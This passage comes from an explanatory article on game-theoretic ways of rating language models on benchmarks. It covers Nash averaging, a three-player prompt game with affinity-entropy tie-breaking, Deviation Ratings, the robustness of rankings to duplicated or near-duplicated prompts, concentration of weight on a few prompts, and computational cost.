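A prompt that both models fail equally now earns the prompt player nothing. If the two model players settled on the same model, the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt to another. The rebel's penalty keeps them from doing so.

A choice's rating is the change in a player's average payoff if that player switched to it while the others kept to their equilibrium strategies. No rating can be above 0, because no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium. The published ratings of the models are the ratings of the king's choices.

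### Choosing among equilibria

In Nash averaging, one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player games like this, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The three-player game lacks this property, as does Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other. In one equilibrium of Chicken, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, in another they do the reverse, and in a third each swerves with probability 11/12. Ratings based on these equilibria would differ.

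Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in their game in which no player randomizes. They come from five combinations of a prompt and a king's model, each paired with any of the 16 other models as the rebel's choice. Such an equilibrium can arise when one model gets the highest possible verdict against every other model on a single prompt. In one of the five combinations, the king's model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and the prompt is a request to write a short Python function. A ranking based on an equilibrium with this combination would depend entirely on that prompt.

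To choose a more sensible equilibrium, the method starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs. The equilibrium at the end of this path is generally unique. In a comparison with 127 other equilibria, it was the least risky, meaning that the players still did relatively well when each might be following a different equilibrium.

The result can depend on where the path starts. The usual starting point is the mix with the highest Shannon entropy, which gives every choice the same probability. Suppose a player's list contains one copy of option A and b copies of option B. Each entry gets probability 1/(1 + b), so B gets b/(1 + b) in total, which is 50% with one copy and 90% with nine. Adding copies can therefore change the result, which the game was meant to prevent.

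The same problem can affect Nash averaging, which chooses the equilibrium with the highest entropy. In the five-model example, prompts 1 and 2 have a combined weight of 0.53, and many ways of dividing it between them are equilibria. Nash averaging splits it evenly. If an evaluator adds a copy of prompt 1, each of the three prompts gets a third of the 0.53, so the first skill's weight rises to 0.35 and the second's falls to 0.18. Expert 2's rating drops from 0.26 to 0.18, below the Safe Generalist's 0.20.

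Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies never change the ratings, but their proof shows only that dividing a prompt's weight among its copies gives an equilibrium, not that this equilibrium has the highest entropy. The guarantee holds when there is only one equilibrium. When there are several, copies still don't change the shared rating of the top models, but they can change the ratings of lower models.

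Liu and colleagues repair the tie-break with what they call affinity entropy. For exact copies, and with the setting they use, it is

affinity entropy = 1 − sum over groups of copies of (total weight of the group)².

For A and b copies of B, the affinity entropy is 1 − a² − (1 − a)², where a is A's weight. It is highest when a is 1/2, however many copies of B there are. In the five-model example, choosing the equilibrium with the highest affinity entropy again gives the first two skills 0.26 each, with or without the copy.

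The full formula also covers choices that are similar but not identical, using a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of choices. Unlike the text-based weights, this similarity is based on results. Two prompts have a similarity of 1 only if they give the prompt player the same payoff for every pair of models.

### The experiment with adversarial copies

Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard with 17 models. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare each pair of models' answers to each prompt eight times, four with the answers in each order, for a total of 544,000 verdicts. For each prompt and pair, they used the average of the eight verdicts as the payoff.

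Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the top-ranked model. To lower its rank, they added copies of prompts on which it did badly. They drew each prompt with a probability proportional to e^(−10 × the model's average verdict on that prompt), so a prompt with an average of −0.2 was about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with an average of +0.2.

Before any copies were added, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places apart. With 250 copies, a third of the enlarged set, Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped sharply in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies. When Shannon entropy replaced affinity entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed as well, so solving the game isn't enough without a suitable tie-break.

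The method is built to ignore exact copies, so the stable ranking is mostly a check that the calculation works as designed. The original equilibrium ranking also looked reasonable, which is more informative because a useless rating that tied every model would ignore copies too.

The judge placed itself first, perhaps because it favors its own answers. This possible bias matters for the ranking, but much less for testing whether a rating ignores copies, because that test compares rankings made from the same verdicts before and after the attack. To learn which model is best, an evaluator would need human verdicts or judges from several developers.

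### A prompt's rating and its weight

The three-player game gives each prompt two numbers, which measure different things. A prompt's equilibrium rating reflects how much the models differ on it when the king and the rebel choose them with their equilibrium probabilities. This is the separability described earlier, but with each pair of models weighted by how often the two players pick it instead of equally. A prompt that strong models always pass and weak ones always fail may have high ordinary separability but gets a low rating if the two players pick only strong models.

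A prompt's equilibrium weight is the probability that the prompt player picks it, and it determines how much the prompt affects the models' ratings. Copies of a prompt have identical ratings because they separate the models equally well, but they split its weight. If a prompt with a weight of 0.2 gets nine copies, each of the ten can have a weight of 0.02 and keep the original rating.

After Liu and colleagues added 250 copies of prompts, highly rated prompts generally had more weight, but many of the copies had high ratings and little weight. Someone who shortens a benchmark by rating alone could therefore keep all ten copies of a good prompt. They could use the weights to spot the repetition, but not to choose which copy to keep.

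In the simulation of repeated selection, the skills stayed varied under equilibrium ratings because a new prompt's rating depends on the current leading models. Once those models are equally good at coding, another coding prompt gets a low rating, and a prompt on a skill where they still differ gets a higher one.

### Deviation Ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid the choice among equilibria by selecting the ratings directly. Their Deviation Ratings use a broader kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a choice to every player. No player can gain on average by ignoring the signal and always making one fixed choice. A choice's rating is

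rating = average payoff from always making this choice − average payoff from following the signal.

Many signals may satisfy this condition, so the method narrows down the ratings in rounds:

1. Find the signals that make the highest rating as low as possible.
2. Fix the rating of every choice that has to be at that level.
3. Repeat with the remaining choices until each has a rating.

With the payoffs used for Nash averaging, the five-model example takes three rounds. The highest rating can't go below 0, so the first round fixes the Peak Generalist and Expert 3 at 0. The second round rates Experts 1 and 2 at −0.21 each, and the third rates the Safe Generalist at −0.27. Adding a copy of prompt 1 changes none of these ratings. The signal can then divide a weight in more ways, but the same ratings are possible.

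A model that does at least as well as another on every task can't get a lower Deviation Rating. When no model leads on every task, ties are common. Marris and colleagues rated models on 18 tasks from the LiveBench benchmark, using the difference between two models' scores as the payoff. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first. Each had its own strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini.

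They regard such a tie as the right answer when models fill different niches and nobody has said which niche matters more. This agrees with the earlier view that no single weighting is correct. But a tie for first doesn't mean the models are equally useful. Expert 3 ties with the Peak Generalist despite completely failing two of the three prompts, which would matter to most people choosing a general-purpose model.

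The three-player form can also rank an unusual competitor much higher than a plain average does. On a later, larger set of Atari results, the human baseline was 18th of 20 by plain average and 7th by three-player Deviation Rating. The human baseline did relatively well on some games that were hard for the programs, and those games had little influence on the plain average.

In 2026, Kaisers and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the game-based method, introduced a successor called Spectral Rating. It uses text embeddings again instead of a game, so exact copies of a prompt have a small effect on the ratings rather than none.

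### Weight on a few prompts

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging may assess models on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Their objection has a mathematical basis, since a unique equilibrium can't give weight to more prompts than there are models. With the 76 models that Kaisers and colleagues compared on MMLU, at most 76 of the 14,042 questions would count. Even with equal weights, a score of 50% on 76 independent questions has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the full benchmark. When there are several equilibria, choosing the one with the highest entropy can spread the weight over more prompts.

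The three-player ratings have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues observe that a small set of prompts that separate the leading models heavily influences their results. These are arguably the right prompts for comparing the leaders, but some may have weight partly by luck, because random errors in the verdicts also make models look further apart. An evaluator could estimate the uncertainty by resampling the prompts and solving the game again each time.

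Faulty prompts can do more damage than noise. Suppose model A passes 99 of 100 prompts and fails one only because its answer key is wrong. Model B passes 60, including the faulty one. Nash averaging puts half the weight on the faulty prompt and half on the 40 prompts that only A passes, so both models score 0.5 and A loses its 39-point lead.

Concentrated weights do make such errors easier to find, since there are fewer prompts to check. In this example the faulty prompt has 40 times the weight of any other, and anyone who reads it first will probably notice the mistake. Correcting the key puts A ahead again. Using game ratings without reading the most heavily weighted prompts is a serious risk.

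The weights also depend on which models are in the pool. Removing Expert 3 from the five-model example raises the third prompt's weight from 0.47 to 0.86, because no remaining model does well on it. The Safe Generalist then moves from last place to a tie for first with the Peak Generalist, at 0.20. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend a diverse pool for this reason. They also call Nash "a harsh master" and concede that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

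### Near clones

The guarantee covers only exact copies, but near copies don't always change the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near copy of the third task, with scores that differ by one point, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the ranking. Solving the game for the original tasks gives A and C ratings of 85.06 each and B a rating of 85. The near copy gets no weight, so these ratings don't change. If it had received weight, the top rating could have fallen by at most one point.

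Other ratings can change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a version of the game where two players each pick a model, and three models that beat one another in a cycle tie for first. As they gradually strengthen the first model, there is a point at which all the weight moves to it. The second model then drops at once from the tie to a rating that corresponds to an 18% chance of beating the leader. A tiny difference in results near that point can therefore change the order of the models.

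Liu and colleagues tested near clones by adding as many as 1,000 copies whose payoffs were randomly changed by at most 0.01. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while the Elo rankings became steadily more skewed. This is encouraging, but the changes were unrealistically small. Verdicts move in steps of 1/2, so changing one verdict out of eight moves the average by at least 0.06, and a reworded prompt could change many verdicts. Their similarity setting is also so strict that, by their formula, changing one of the 1,088 verdicts on a prompt reduces its similarity to its copy from 1 to almost 0. The stability in this test therefore probably came more from the game itself than from affinity entropy.

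Near copies of models are a related difficulty. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) doubled a pool of eight simulated agents by adding near copies that ranked directly above or below the originals. Ranking errors generally increased for the methods it compared, especially in the top three places. Ranking 16 agents may be harder than ranking eight even without near copies, so the copies may not explain the whole increase.

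### Cost

Judging every pair of models on every prompt takes many verdicts. With 500 prompts and eight verdicts per pair on each prompt, 100 models would need 19.8 million verdicts, 36 times as many as the original 17 models needed. Adding one model to the original 17 would take another 68,000. Liu and colleagues report that their methods can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that handling more would be difficult.

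Prompts with answer keys avoid most of the judging, because an evaluator can subtract one model's score from another's, as Marris and colleagues did with LiveBench. But the number of combinations in the calculation still grows quickly. A Deviation Rating for 17 models and 500 prompts involves 17 × 17 × 500, or 144,500, combinations. For 76 models on all of MMLU, there are about 81 million. Grouping the prompts into tasks makes this manageable, but repeated prompts can again skew the average within each task.

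Arena's votes fit the method poorly, because only two models answer each prompt and most of the table is empty. In a recent large application, *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Liu and Gemp, compared ten models that played each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and deception. They used a game-theoretic rating only for Werewolf, where a raw win rate mixes a model's skill with the luck of its role and team. They used about 31,000 games to estimate a separate contribution for each role. They used Bradley-Terry for chess and total winnings for poker.
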